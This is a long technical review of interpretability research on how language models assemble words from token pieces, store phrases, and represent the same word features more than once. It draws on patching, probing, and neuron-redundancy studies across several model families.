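The vectors from the three most important attention heads have an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 to the embedding of the whole word, so the feed-forward part has to turn them into something much closer to the word. Silencing the feed-forward part at Layer 1 lowered the similarity of successful splits from 0.95 to 0.78. This is still far above the 0.51 of "food", so the rest of the network supplied a good part of the word without the feed-forward part at Layer 1.

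Silencing the feed-forward part of Layer 0 did about as much damage. That layer cannot be a second store for "poor", because nothing about "po" has reached the position of "or" by then. It presumably prepares the single piece for the next step. Beyond Layer 3, silencing any one feed-forward part left the similarity above 0.93. Either those later layers add little to the word, or several of them add the same thing, so that losing one makes little difference. Silencing them one at a time cannot distinguish these possibilities.

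### Longer words and other models

Words split into more pieces take more layers to assemble. The residual stream at the last position closes 80% of the gap by Layer 2 for two-piece words and by Layer 6 for six-piece words. The third piece adds about three layers, and each further piece adds less than one.

The middle pieces help by relaying information about the first. Busigin and Pinter showed this with pairs such as "ant-ic-ipa-tion" and "part-ic-ipa-tion", which differ only at the start. They replaced the activity at the middle positions of the successful word with activity from the failed one. Replacing all the middle positions at once lowered the similarity at the last position by as much as 9% for three-piece words and 21% for five-piece words. For five-piece words, this drop was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing each position separately. They interpret this as partial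 redundancy, in which the other middle positions partly compensate when one is disrupted.

The three attention heads at Layer 1 also had a larger effect together than separately, but they were adding a missing signal, so this suggests that they depend on each other. When removing components together has a larger effect than removing them separately, it suggests that each can compensate for the loss of the others. The relays compensate for each other in carrying information about the first piece to the last, so they are parallel routes for a copy of that information, not a second store of the word.

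Busigin and Pinter repeated the main experiments on twelve models from eight families, with 410 million to 7.1 billion parameters. In all twelve, attention brought the word pieces together and the feed-forward parts combined them, but the number of layers involved varied with how the model represents word order.

| Position encoding | Models | Layer at which 80% of the gap is closed, two pieces | Same, four pieces |
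|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | GPT-J 6B, Pythia 410M, 1B and 6.9B, Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2 2B | 1–3 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM 7B1 | 5 | 17 |
| Learned | OPT 1.3B and 6.7B, GPT-Neo 1.3B, GPT-2 Large and XL | 5–10 | 11–17 |

Rotary encoding and ALiBi give attention direct access to the distance between two tokens. Models with learned encoding have a separate vector for each position and must work out distances from those vectors. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head that can pick out the previous token directly can fetch its information in one step. They have not tested this explanation, but size, tokenizer and training data do not explain the split.

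Models combine the words of a multi-word name in a similar way. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) took the vector at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" from successive layers of Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from Llama, and inserted each one into a new prompt to elicit a description. With the vector from Layer 1 or 2, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. With the vector from Layer 4, it described a title held by female sovereigns, and with the one from Layer 5, the title of the wife of the Prince of Wales. It did not name Diana until Layer 6, where it also mentioned her marriage to Prince Charles and her humanitarian work.

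The vector incorporates the nearest words first and the most distant last, as with the pieces of a long word. This looks more like assembly in stages than repeated retrieval of one entry. It does not show that Layer 6 stores Diana's biography, because the inserted vector still passes through all the remaining layers, which may supply the facts once the vector identifies the person. Diana is also a famous example. In a test on 200 popular and 200 obscure names, the descriptions matched Wikipedia better with each layer up to about the fifth, but they were much poorer for the obscure names.

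### Reading the whole word at its last piece

Busigin and Pinter could study only words that have their own token, because they needed the unsplit word for comparison. *From Tokens to Words* also covers misspelled words and words that the tokenizer always splits.

For the artificial splits, such as "ca" plus "ts", the Hebrew University team compared the stream at the last piece with every row of the embedding table. In Llama 2 7B, the nearest row was the whole word's in more than 80% of cases at Layer 15, and for 93.2% of words in at least one layer. They then introduced typos by swapping, deleting or inserting a letter, which usually breaks a word into unfamiliar pieces. At the best layer, the nearest row still belonged to the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time, whereas a lexicon that required an exact sequence of pieces would have failed on these typos.

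Words without a token have no row to compare with, so the team inserted the vector from each word's last piece into a prompt to repeat the word. With vectors from Layers 5 to 7, the model produced the full word in 64% of cases, even though it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked. These words may be missing from the model's lexicon, or the model may represent them in a form that this prompt cannot extract.

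The team also tested whether the vectors merely reflect which pieces often occur together. They made nonwords by shuffling the pieces of real words, keeping typical endings at the end. A simple classifier distinguished words from nonwords with up to 89% accuracy from the last piece, but only 61% from the piece before it, although the earlier pieces are equally part of the familiar sequence.

The Layer 15 result can be consistent with the finding that most of the work in Llama 2 7B is over by Layer 2, because the two experiments measure different stages. Busigin and Pinter's patches show when the stream contains enough information for the remaining layers to finish the word, whereas the comparison with the table shows when the vector resembles the word's own row. Layers after the second may therefore still contribute knowledge about the word.

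### Does more than one layer supply the word?

The Hebrew University team came closest to testing this directly. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and looked for feed-forward outputs that indicated the whole word by themselves. These outputs came from about 5% of the layers, or one or two of the 32. When the team removed them, the share of words they could recover from the stream fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of other feed-forward outputs had almost no effect.

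If the remaining 30 or so layers had held a second usable copy, more of the words should have survived. But the test removed every output that matched the word, including both when two layers each supplied it, so the result cannot show whether one of them would have been enough. The method itself also accounts for part of the fall, because the team removed the outputs that pointed most clearly to the row they were looking for.

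To avoid that circularity, the team ran a second experiment in which they split country names in two and asked the model for each country's capital. The model answered 88% of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 74% when the team removed random feed-forward outputs and to 41% when they removed those that matched the country's name. The model depended on the matching outputs, and the other layers could make up for only some of the loss.

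*From Tokens to Words* describes the lexicon as "soft", meaning that several vectors combine to form a word and more than one layer may store it. This is an assumption based on earlier research, not a result of the ablations. Together with Busigin and Pinter's findings, the evidence favors several early layers that each add a part, with one or two adding the most recognizable part, though the parts could still overlap somewhat.

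It is also unclear whether the layers contain entries at all. Busigin and Pinter cite a smooth rise in similarity as evidence against a lookup, but that rise came from scaling the layer's output. If the layer had retrieved a ready-made vector for "poor", halving that vector would also have produced an intermediate result. Gradually varying the signal from "po" that enters the layer would be a better test, because a lookup should then switch on at some point.

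Whichever account is right, engineers can store a duplicate of what these layers produce. The Hebrew University team extracted vectors for words that the tokenizer splits and used them to create new rows in the embedding and unembedding matrices, without changing any of Llama 2 7B's layers. The new model could take in "unhappiness" as one token or build it from three. It predicted the next token in English Wikipedia text with 51.9% overall accuracy, compared with 52.2% for the original, and had fewer tokens to process. Other recent models have a separate n-gram table, trained with the rest of the network, that does some of the work of combining word pieces into words.

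### Pairs of pieces in GPT-2's weights

All these experiments observe a model while it processes text, which reveals stored knowledge only indirectly. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) looked for this knowledge directly in the weights. They studied the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters.

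A head's attention score determines how strongly one token draws on an earlier one. In GPT-2, the input to the first layer is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, so the formula for the score can be multiplied out into separate terms. Kamoda and colleagues obtained six. The term that depends on both tokens, and whose numerator contains no position vector, is

e_i W_h e_jᵀ / (σ_i σ_j)

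Here e_i and e_j are the embedding rows of the current and the earlier token, W_h combines the weights head h uses to compare tokens, and the two σ values come from the layer's normalization. A high value means the head tends to connect these two tokens in any text.

They fixed the current token as "iens" and calculated the term for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In head 7, "sap" scored highest and "Al" second highest, which give "sapiens" and "Aliens". Across the vocabulary, the head's scores separated pairs that occur in web text from other pairs with an average AUROC of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two other terms, which depend on position, favor nearby tokens. Together, the terms direct attention to pieces that are close by and likely to belong to the same word.

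Head 4 also ranks "sap" first for "iens", so the weights of two heads encode that these pieces belong together. This is about the closest this research comes to showing a stored duplicate, but the duplication is limited. The heads encode which piece to attend to, not what "sapiens" means, and both rely on the same two rows of the embedding table. They may also pass on different information about "sap". An ablation would be needed to test whether either head could replace the other.

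Kamoda and colleagues' analysis covers only the start of the process, because Busigin and Pinter found that the larger GPT-2 models need about seven layers to join two pieces. Kamoda and colleagues also point out that a model must avoid joining neighboring tokens that are already whole words, but their analysis doesn't explain how GPT-2 does this.

### What happens to the pieces

Once a model has assembled "northeastern", the piece "astern" is less useful. Feucht and colleagues found a sign of this in 2024, before the patching experiments. They trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify the current token and its neighbors from the stream at one position. At most positions, the probes' accuracy fell gradually from layer to layer, but at the last piece of a word or name, accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell sharply within the first few layers. The researchers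 called this erasure and interpreted it as a trace of the process that forms words.

They also turned the effect into a score for finding the words that a model treats as units. Let δ(t,i) be the drop, between Layer 1 and Layer 9, in the probability that a probe at position t gives to the correct token i places away. For a sequence of n tokens from position p to position q, the score is

ψ = [δ(q,0) + Σ s(t,i) δ(t,i)] / (1 + 2n)

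The sum covers every position t in the sequence and the two tokens before it (i = −1 and −2). The sign s is +1 if the forgotten token lies inside the sequence and −1 if it lies outside, so a sequence scores highly when the model forgets tokens inside it but not tokens outside it.

The method produced about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 7B from 500 Wikipedia articles, and 44.9% of them were multi-token words or names. It found only 1.6% of all such words in the articles. For Llama 3 8B, whose vocabulary is four times as large, just 5% of the sequences were words or names, and many others were stock phrases or bits of code. A high score may therefore indicate a unit, but a low score is weak evidence that the model doesn't know a word.

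Erasure is evidence against one form of redundancy, in which the last position keeps both the word and its pieces in a form that a linear probe can easily read. The residual stream would normally carry a copy of "astern" up through the layers, but here the layers seem to overwrite it. The pieces still have their rows in the embedding table, and erasure is much weaker at the earlier pieces of a name. Erasure doesn't show whether two layers store the word, because the pieces could disappear after one retrieval or after several.

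Information can also remain in a model when a probe fails to find it. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) report in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* that Llama 2 7B represents meaning and literal form in separate parts of its activity. When they transformed the model's vectors with the weights of attention heads that copy word meanings, analogies such as "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" gave the right answer ("Beijing") 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the raw vectors. The weights of heads that copy literal tokens brought out form instead, as in "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" equals "dancing". A copy of a word's form can thus persist in a part of the activity that a comparison of whole vectors would largely miss.

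### One word with several entries

The embedding table also contains duplication, because many common words have separate rows for different spellings. *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* counted entries that differ from another entry only in a space, capital letters or a plural "s". They made up 35% of Llama 2's vocabulary, 43% of GPT-4's and 46% of Claude 2.1's. Capitalization can also change how many tokens a word takes, as in Llama 2 7B, which represents "Hawaii" as two tokens but "hawaii" as four.

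To measure the effect of such duplicates, the study gave every token in a small GPT-2-style model an identical twin and chose between the two at random each time the token occurred in the training text. Nothing in the input marked the twins as the same, yet their embedding rows converged to an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, and higher for frequent tokens. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on language tasks using only one member of each pair, its accuracy was 71% with either member. However, the model with duplicates needed about 17% more training data to reach the same performance.

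Natural duplicates such as "now" and "Now" were less alike, with an average similarity of about 0.4. Merging all three kinds of duplicates raised the model's perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next token, where lower is better) from 20.99 to 22.08. Perplexity fell back to 21.15 when the researchers added a learned vector for each kind of difference, so that "Now" became the row for "now" plus a general marker for capitals. This suggests that the separate rows store much of the same information, along with a difference that is largely the same from word to word. The models had around 100 million parameters and were trained only on English, so the proportions may differ in large models.

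Duplicates also arise when the model receives the same word split in different ways. Busigin and Pinter found that Llama 2 7B's predictions depend on where the word is split. After "ad" plus "vanced", the model predicts nearly the same continuations as after the undivided "advanced", such as "technology". After "advance" plus "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word, "draft" or "diet".

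Such failures matter less over whole texts than one might expect. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three chat models English questions from 20 benchmarks, with the text split into tokens at random. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B 73.1%. Even with one token per letter, Qwen kept 90.8%.

However, the models do not respond identically to the versions. Before training on instructions, they often processed the meaning of a text split into letters correctly but continued it with odd spellings, such as "I aam glade", as though the original had contained mistakes. Splitting can even improve accuracy, as when Llama 3.1 8B counted the letters in a word correctly 73.5% of the time with the letters given separately and 66.5% with the usual tokens. The split version evidently makes the spelling easier to use than the row for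 the whole word does, so the two routes supply much the same meaning but not the same lexical information.

Models tolerate unusual splits less well outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested 27 languages. Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 23.7% of its normal performance, more than twice as much as Qwen3 8B (11.4%) or Gemma 3 12B (9.9%). Losses were largest in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. Fine-tuning on varied splits of English text improved the results in other languages too. English examples cannot have taught the models new entries for Turkish or Hindi words, so at least part of what the models learned must be a general skill at joining pieces.

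## Do models store whole words and phrases that they could compose?

A model that has learned in general how to combine word parts does not need a separate entry for "walked", because "walk" and "-ed" determine its form and meaning, but it might store one anyway. Linguists have long debated whether human speakers store such words, and several recent studies address the same question for language models.

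### The debate about human speakers

English speakers have to memorize "went" because nothing about "go" predicts it, whereas "walked" follows a rule that works for thousands of verbs. On the words-and-rules view, which Steven Pinker and Michael Ullman defended in 2002, speakers store only the irregular forms and compute the regular ones as needed. Given the invented word "wug", children can form the plural "wugs", which they cannot have memorized, so they must be able to generalize. Some people with brain damage have more trouble with regular past tenses and others with irregular ones, which suggests that the two kinds depend on different systems. Rules would also save storage, since in a language with many inflections a few rules could replace tens of thousands of entries for regular forms.

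Usage-based linguists argue that speakers store what they encounter often, even if a rule also predicts it. Joan Bybee, a prominent advocate of this view, sees no reason to think that the brain avoids redundant storage, as the argument from economy assumes, or that storing all the words of a language would strain its capacity. Bybee accepts that speakers may assemble rare regular forms from their parts. In a 2001 book, she also argued that speakers must already store a phrase whole before it can develop peculiarities of its own.

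Much of the evidence that people store forms they could compose comes from frequency effects. Stemberger and MacWhinney (1986) reported that speakers make fewer inflection errors on frequent words, including regular ones. Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, take this as a sign that speakers retrieve those forms whole. They also cite the finding that people shorten "don't" more in "I don't know" than in "I don't go", which is hard to explain if speakers use the same entry for "don't" in both phrases. Booij (2002) mentions evidence that Italian speakers store frequent, completely regular plurals, and points out that people can have a rule and still store some of its outputs. The stored copy is then redundant, because the speaker can either look the form up or build it with the rule.

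### Why a model's predictions are a poor guide

Jian and Manning (2026) followed GPT-2 Small through its training to find out whether it learns general patterns or individual words. The model's next-token predictions began to separate classes of verbs, such as "give" and "sell" from "go" and "walk", about 50 training steps before they separated verbs within a class. Jian and Manning concluded that the model learns the abstract class first.

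Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, found the same order in a simulated learner that cannot form classes. It memorizes each verb separately and transfers nothing between verbs. In 85% of runs, the classes separated first as the learner moved smoothly from uniform guesses toward each verb's true pattern.

The difference between the two tests explains this result. The class test only requires a verb to be consistently closer to its own class than to the other, however small the distances are. The test for individual verbs requires the average distance within a class to exceed a fixed threshold. A learner can therefore pass the first test but not the second while all the distances are still tiny. A second memorizing learner passed either test first, depending on how strongly single observations affected its estimates.

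Houghton and Kapatsinski also doubt that word-specific and class-level knowledge can be separated when a network spreads both over the same units. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues addressed this in *Everyone Was Right* (October 2026) by looking at network activity instead of predictions.

### Separating the word, the class and the combination

"Walk" can be a noun or a verb. Its vector as a verb might consist of something common to all uses of "walk" plus something common to all verbs, in which case the combination would add nothing of its own. To measure how far this is true, Houghton and colleagues average a model's vectors for each word in each class and divide the average into four parts:

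M[i,c] = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i,c)

M[i,c] is the average vector for word i in class c, and μ is the mean of all these averages. The item component α(i) is the word's mean minus μ, and the class component β(c) is the class's mean minus μ. The interaction γ(i,c) is what remains of M[i,c] after subtracting μ, α(i) and β(c), and it is specific to that word in that class.

Suppose that one of the numbers in the vector has these averages:

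| | Noun | Verb | Word mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk | 11 | 17 | 14 |
| run | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Class mean | 9 | 11 | 10 |

The overall mean is 10. "Walk" averages 4 above it and "run" 4 below, while verbs average 1 above and nouns 1 below. Adding the parts for "walk" as a verb gives 10 + 4 + 1 = 15, but the actual value is 17, so the interaction is +2. The same calculation gives −2 for "walk" as a noun, +2 for "run" as a noun and −2 for "run" as a verb.

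To compare the components, the researchers square each one and add up the squares over all the cells. In this example, the sums are 64 for the item, 4 for the class and 16 for the interaction, or 76%, 5% and 19% of the total. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the sums include all of them.

Each average comes from a limited number of sentences, so chance features of those sentences would end up in the interaction. Houghton and colleagues therefore split the sentences at random into two halves, calculate the components in each, and count only what the halves have in common. On artificial vectors with no interaction, they detected one about 5% of the time, the error rate they had aimed for.

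### The interaction in six models

They applied the method to three Pythia models and three BabyLM models, which learn from a small corpus of the kind of language available to children. The test words came from annotated English texts. There were 78 word forms that occurred at least ten times each as a noun and as a verb, and 49 nouns that occurred at least ten times each as a subject and as an object. These are the shares at the final layer, in percent:

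| Model | Noun/verb: item | Class | Interaction | Subject/object: item | Class | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 125M | 83.2 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 90.3 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| BabyLM 350M | 81.0 | 6.4 | 12.6 | 89.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| BabyLM 1.3B | 84.3 | 4.9 | 10.8 | 89.4 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| Pythia 160M | 68.8 | 7.7 | 23.5 | 82.8 | 7.8 | 9.4 |
| Pythia 410M | 65.6 | 9.5 | 24.8 | 83.8 | 7.4 | 8.8 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 67.0 | 8.4 | 24.6 | 82.8 | 7.8 | 9.4 |

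At layer 0, the interaction was below 0.01 of the total in every model. This is unsurprising, since both uses of "walk" start from the same embedding row. The interaction grew with depth to between 0.05 and 0.24. For nouns and verbs, it was about twice as large in Pythia as in BabyLM, while model size made little difference. Pythia was trained on about 300 billion tokens and BabyLM on about 3 billion, including repeats, but their texts also differ in kind, so the amount of training may not fully explain the gap.

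These shares describe only the averages. The interaction accounts for 2–8% of the total variation across tokens, and 56–72% of that variation is specific to the sentence.

Houghton and colleagues also measured whether the components point in the same directions. Less than 1% of the item component lies along the class direction, so the two are almost at right angles. The interaction overlaps more, with 7% to 24% of it lying within the directions that the item and class components span, or 3.5 to 11.2 times what a random orientation would produce. Two parts of a vector can be at right angles and still carry the same information, so these percentages don't measure how much information the components share.

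### Class information in two forms

To find out what the interaction contains, the researchers removed the direction that separates the average noun from the average verb. They then trained a separate probe for each word, for example to distinguish "walk" as a noun from "walk" as a verb. In Pythia 1.4B, the probes distinguished nouns from verbs with 94% accuracy and subjects from objects with 84% accuracy. In BabyLM 1.3B, the figures were 90% and 80%. Chance is 50%, and probes trained on shuffled labels scored 50–52%.

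Grammatical class is therefore redundant in the sense that the vector marks it once in a direction common to all words and again in a way that depends on the word. In a simplified vector with three numbers, the first identifies the word, the second is the shared mark of class, and the third is the interaction between word and class.

| Word and class | Word | Shared class | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
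| walk, noun | 4 | −1 | −2 |
| walk, verb | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| run, noun | −4 | −1 | 2 |
| run, verb | −4 | 1 | −2 |

If the word is "walk", either the second or the third number reveals the class, so the overlap between them is one bit.

The third number, the interaction, reveals the class only in combination with the word, as in the coin example, because +2 means "verb" for "walk" and "noun" for "run". Something similar holds in the real models, where the interaction averages out to zero across the words of each class. If the shared mark disappeared, a later layer that detects verbs in general could not simply use the interaction instead, because it would need to interpret the interaction differently for different words.

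The result also concerns activity, not weights. A single computation could produce both marks, and then there would be no second store of anything.

### Other explanations for the interaction

The study includes no ablation or steering, so it does not establish whether the model uses the interaction. One indirect sign of influence is that the interaction's share changed by no more than 4.5 percentage points when the researchers repeated the decomposition on the next-token scores that the unembedding matrix produces. The interaction therefore reaches the model's output, but that could just mean that different words tend to follow "walk" as a noun and "walk" as a verb. It doesn't show that the model uses the interaction to determine the word's class.

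Differences in meaning may account for part of the probes' success. The noun "park" usually refers to a green space, and the verb usually involves a car. A model has to represent these meanings differently, and a probe that can distinguish them can also distinguish the noun from the verb. This explanation works less well for subjects and objects, since "dog" means the same thing in both roles. As expected, the interaction is smaller for them, but the probes still succeed.

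The rest of the sentence is another possible source. If attention has copied information about a preceding "the" to the position of "walk", a probe can guess that "walk" is a noun. Houghton and colleagues tried to predict the interaction from the previous word's vector alone, using a mapping trained on other words, and could predict only 8–21% of it at the deepest layer. This is good evidence that the interaction is more than a copy of the context. It is weaker evidence about the probes, because they read the vectors of individual tokens, which still contain plenty of information about the sentence.

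Their experiment with artificial languages is the most instructive test because they controlled what there was to learn. Each language had 60 word forms in four classes, and small networks learned to predict the next token. In some languages, the word and the class contributed separately, and their combination had no effect. Networks with a ReLU, a standard function that replaces negative numbers with zero, still developed a detectable interaction in 45% of runs, while networks without a ReLU could not develop one.

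A single unit shows why. Suppose it sums two inputs, one that is +1 for "walk" and −1 for "run", and another that is +1 for a verb and −1 for a noun. The sums are 2 for "walk" as a verb, −2 for "run" as a noun, and 0 for the other two combinations. The ReLU changes the −2 to 0, so only "walk" as a verb has a value above zero. The mean of the four values is now 0.5, and "walk" and the verb class each add 0.5, which predicts 1.5 for "walk" as a verb. The actual value is 2, which leaves an interaction of 0.5 that comes from the ReLU rather than from the language.

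So a network can have a distinct vector for "walk" as a verb without storing an entry for it. The interaction in these small networks had a median of only 0.0056 at the widest layer, compared with 0.05–0.24 in the language models. But a transformer applies many non-linear steps one after another, so the small networks don't show how much interaction its design alone would create. Measuring the interaction in a transformer with random weights would give a better baseline.

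### "Up" in frequent phrases

The same question applies to phrases such as "pick up". In the June 2026 study, Houghton, Zhou and Pluth reasoned that if a model represents a frequent phrase as a unit, its "up" should become less like an ordinary "up". They trained a probe to distinguish the vector for "up" from those of other words, using 1,000 sentences in which "up" was a preposition, as in "up the stairs". They then applied the probe to "up" after a verb and recorded how confidently it identified the word as "up".

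They related this score to each phrase's frequency and predictability. Frequency is the logarithm of the number of times the phrase occurs in a corpus. Predictability is the log odds that "up" follows the verb, so a rare phrase can be highly predictable if its verb seldom occurs without "up". They tested OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 4,081 phrases, three BabyLM models on 1,039 phrases, and Whisper-small, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on 1,460 phrases in recorded speech. Whisper has an encoder, which processes the sound, and a decoder, which writes the text.

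Frequent phrases might also differ in meaning; "give up", for example, has little to do with upward movement. The researchers therefore trained a second probe that also had to recognize "up" inside words such as "cup" and "puppy". The table shows how much final-layer scores changed when frequency or predictability rose by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks results whose 95% interval includes zero.

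| Model | Preposition probe: frequency | Predictability | Probe including "cup": frequency | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | −1.00 | −2.72 | −0.84 | −2.00 |
| BabyLM 125M | −0.42 | −0.20 | −0.76 | −0.09* |
| BabyLM 350M | −0.71 | −0.23 | −0.71 | −0.87 |
| BabyLM 1.3B | −0.74 | −0.14 | −0.84 | +0.14 |
| Whisper decoder | −0.18 | −0.70 | +0.05* | −0.78 |
| Whisper encoder | +0.06* | −0.07* | +0.19 | −0.14 |

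In all four text models, the representation of "up" was less recognizable as that word in more frequent phrases, whichever probe the researchers used. Predictability had a large effect in OLMo but a small and inconsistent one in the BabyLM models. The study suggests that larger models are more sensitive to predictability, but the three BabyLM models show no such trend, and OLMo also had far more training data. For speech, Whisper's decoder mostly resembled the text models, but its encoder did not. The Whisper analyses controlled for how long speakers took to say "up", so shortened pronunciation is unlikely to explain the decoder's result.

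For an average phrase in OLMo, the preposition probe's score was 8.25, which corresponds to odds of about 3,800 to 1 that the word is "up". For a phrase one standard deviation more predictable, the odds fall to about 250 to 1. The probe can still easily recognize "up", so if OLMo does represent the phrase as a unit, it represents "up" as well.

Houghton, Zhou and Pluth interpret the trend as holistic storage. They argue that if the model composed every phrase, the vector for "up" would be the same in all of them. This requirement is too strict for a transformer, because attention brings information about the verb to the position of "up" in any phrase, familiar or not. The second probe only partly solves the problem of meaning, because half of its examples of "up" were still prepositions, and the "up" in "give up" resembles neither those nor the "up" in "cup". A comparison limited to phrases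 whose meaning is transparent, such as "climb up", would be more convincing.

The results only partly match human behavior. In an earlier experiment by Kapatsinski and Radicke, people pressed a button when they heard "up". They responded faster in phrases of medium frequency than in rare ones, but slowed down again in the most frequent phrases. The models reproduce the decline for frequent phrases but not the initial improvement. Their results are closer to the erasure that Feucht and colleagues found at the last token of multi-token words. That erasure also leaves open whether the model retrieved the whole word or assembled it from its parts.

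### Word order in "bread and butter"

English speakers say "bread and butter" far more often than "butter and bread". Such pairs are called binomials, and people order them partly from memory and partly by general preferences, such as putting the shorter word first. For rare pairs like "alibis and excuses", which people may have heard once or never, they rely mainly on these preferences.

Houghton, Sagae and Morgan (2025), in *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences*, tested whether language models do the same. They calculated the probability of each order of 594 binomials in eight models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama 3 70B. For each binomial, they used two predictors on the same scale: how often each order occurs in a large collection of books, and which order the general preferences favor.

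The observed order had a strong effect in every model, with coefficients from 3.07 to 5.64. In Llama 3 70B the coefficient was 5.00, so the odds of a given order are about 150 times higher for a pair that always occurs in that order than for one that never does. The general preferences had no clear effect in any model. In seven of the eight models, the observed order mattered more for frequent pairs.

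This is evidence that models memorize particular phrases, and do so better the more often the phrases appear in training. It is weaker evidence that they store phrases whole. A model can favor "bread and butter" just by learning that "butter" is likely after "bread and", which could be a link between words rather than an entry for the phrase. The stored information is also not clearly redundant. It would be redundant if a model had both a memory of the pair and a general preference that predicted its order, but the study found an effect only of the memory. Houghton, Sagae and Morgan caution that the models may have learned the general preferences without using them for pairs that appeared in training.

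Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, looked for this knowledge in a model's activity. They trained probes on Qwen3 4B, using 75 pairs in eight languages, to predict how fixed the order of each pair is. For pairs absent from the training data in every language, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the actual values. The model thus seems to have a general signal for how conventional a phrase is, in addition to the information it stores about each phrase.

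Steering the model along the probe's direction changed its ordering preferences, an effect that a probe alone can't show. But large positive steering weakened the preferences overall, and negative steering also weakened the preference for "men and women". If the direction controlled the strength of a preference, one of the two should have strengthened it. Part of the effect may therefore be general disruption, which could be tested by comparing it with the effect of steering in random directions.

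Models can learn general rules of word order when there is nothing to memorize. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, removed every noun phrase with more than one modifier from the training text of models in three sizes. The trained models still preferred orders like "these two red cars", where the adjective is closest to the noun and "these" is furthest away. The strength of association between individual modifiers and nouns did not explain the preference. Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues (2024), in *Black Big Boxes*, found that when models order adjectives, they mostly follow the frequencies in their training data but also order combinations they have never seen. Adjectives are therefore a better place than binomials to look for a model that has both learned a general rule and memorized phrases the rule predicts.

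## Are word features repeated across many units of one layer?

If a model has memorized "bread and butter", that knowledge must be in the weights of particular units. A unit, or neuron, in a layer's feed-forward part computes one number, its activation, from the vector at a given position. It then multiplies its own fixed vector by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream. A layer has thousands of units, so several could respond to the same word and add the same information.

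The obvious test is to set one unit's activation to zero and check whether the model's predictions get worse. They often barely change, which could have several causes.

### Why losing one unit changes so little

Suppose that 100 units in a layer together signal that a verb is in the past tense. If they are copies, each fires on every past-tense verb and supplies a hundredth of the signal, so silencing one removes 1% of it. If they form a distributed code, each supplies a different part of a pattern, and silencing one still removes about 1% of the signal. However, a researcher could read the tense from any single copy, but not from any single unit of the distributed code. Silencing a unit may also have no effect because the unit has nothing to do with tense, or because a backup compensates for it.

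Silencing units in groups would help, but there are too many groups to try them all. A layer of 1,000 units has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) distinguishes focused neurons, which represent a concept alone, from group neurons, which represent it only in combination. According to the survey, finding groups by ablation requires testing every combination, so researchers use shortcuts, such as first clustering neurons with similar activity.

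Copies can help a network because averaging them reduces error. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) kept random subsets of neurons in the last hidden layer of wide image classifiers and silenced the rest. Above a certain size, a subset performed like a complete network of the same width, and its error fell in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of neurons, as it does when averaging repeated measurements.

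### The 85% figure

The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020), which reported that 85% of the neurons in BERT and 92% of those in XLNet were redundant. "Neuron" here means one of the 768 numbers in the vector that a layer passes on, not a feed-forward unit. Each model has 9,984 of these neurons across its embeddings and 12 layers.

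One study recorded every neuron's activity on about 44,000 tokens and clustered neurons whose activity was correlated. It then kept one random neuron from each cluster and trained classifiers on these neurons for eleven tasks, including labeling grammatical class and judging sentiment. With 85% of BERT's neurons removed, the classifiers were as accurate on average as with all of them.

However, the clusters were loose, because the threshold behind the 85% figure allowed correlations as low as about 0.3, at which one neuron accounts for only 9% of the variation in another. With a much stricter threshold, about 95% of clusters contained neurons from one layer or from adjacent layers. The residual stream would produce clusters across adjacent layers, since it carries much of the same vector from one layer to the next. Dalvi and colleagues also removed neurons only from the classifiers' input,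 so BERT itself still ran with all of them.

Dalvi and colleagues used a different method for their second figure, that at least 92% of neurons are redundant for any given task. They ranked neurons by their usefulness to a classifier and found the smallest set that kept at least 97% of full accuracy. In BERT, that set had 290 neurons for identifying grammatical class, 750 for dividing sentences into phrases, and only 10 for judging whether two questions mean the same. They suggest that word-level tasks need more neurons because the model has to store knowledge about every word. But they had also fine-tuned the models on the sentence-level tasks, which may have concentrated the answers in a few neurons.

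Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that the neurons they call "redundant for a task" include ones that are irrelevant to it. For example, among the words "walk", "walked", "jump" and "jumped", a neuron that separates "walk" from "jump" can be removed if the task is to identify the tense, even if no other neuron holds its information. The 92% therefore includes both duplicates and neurons that hold information the task doesn't need.

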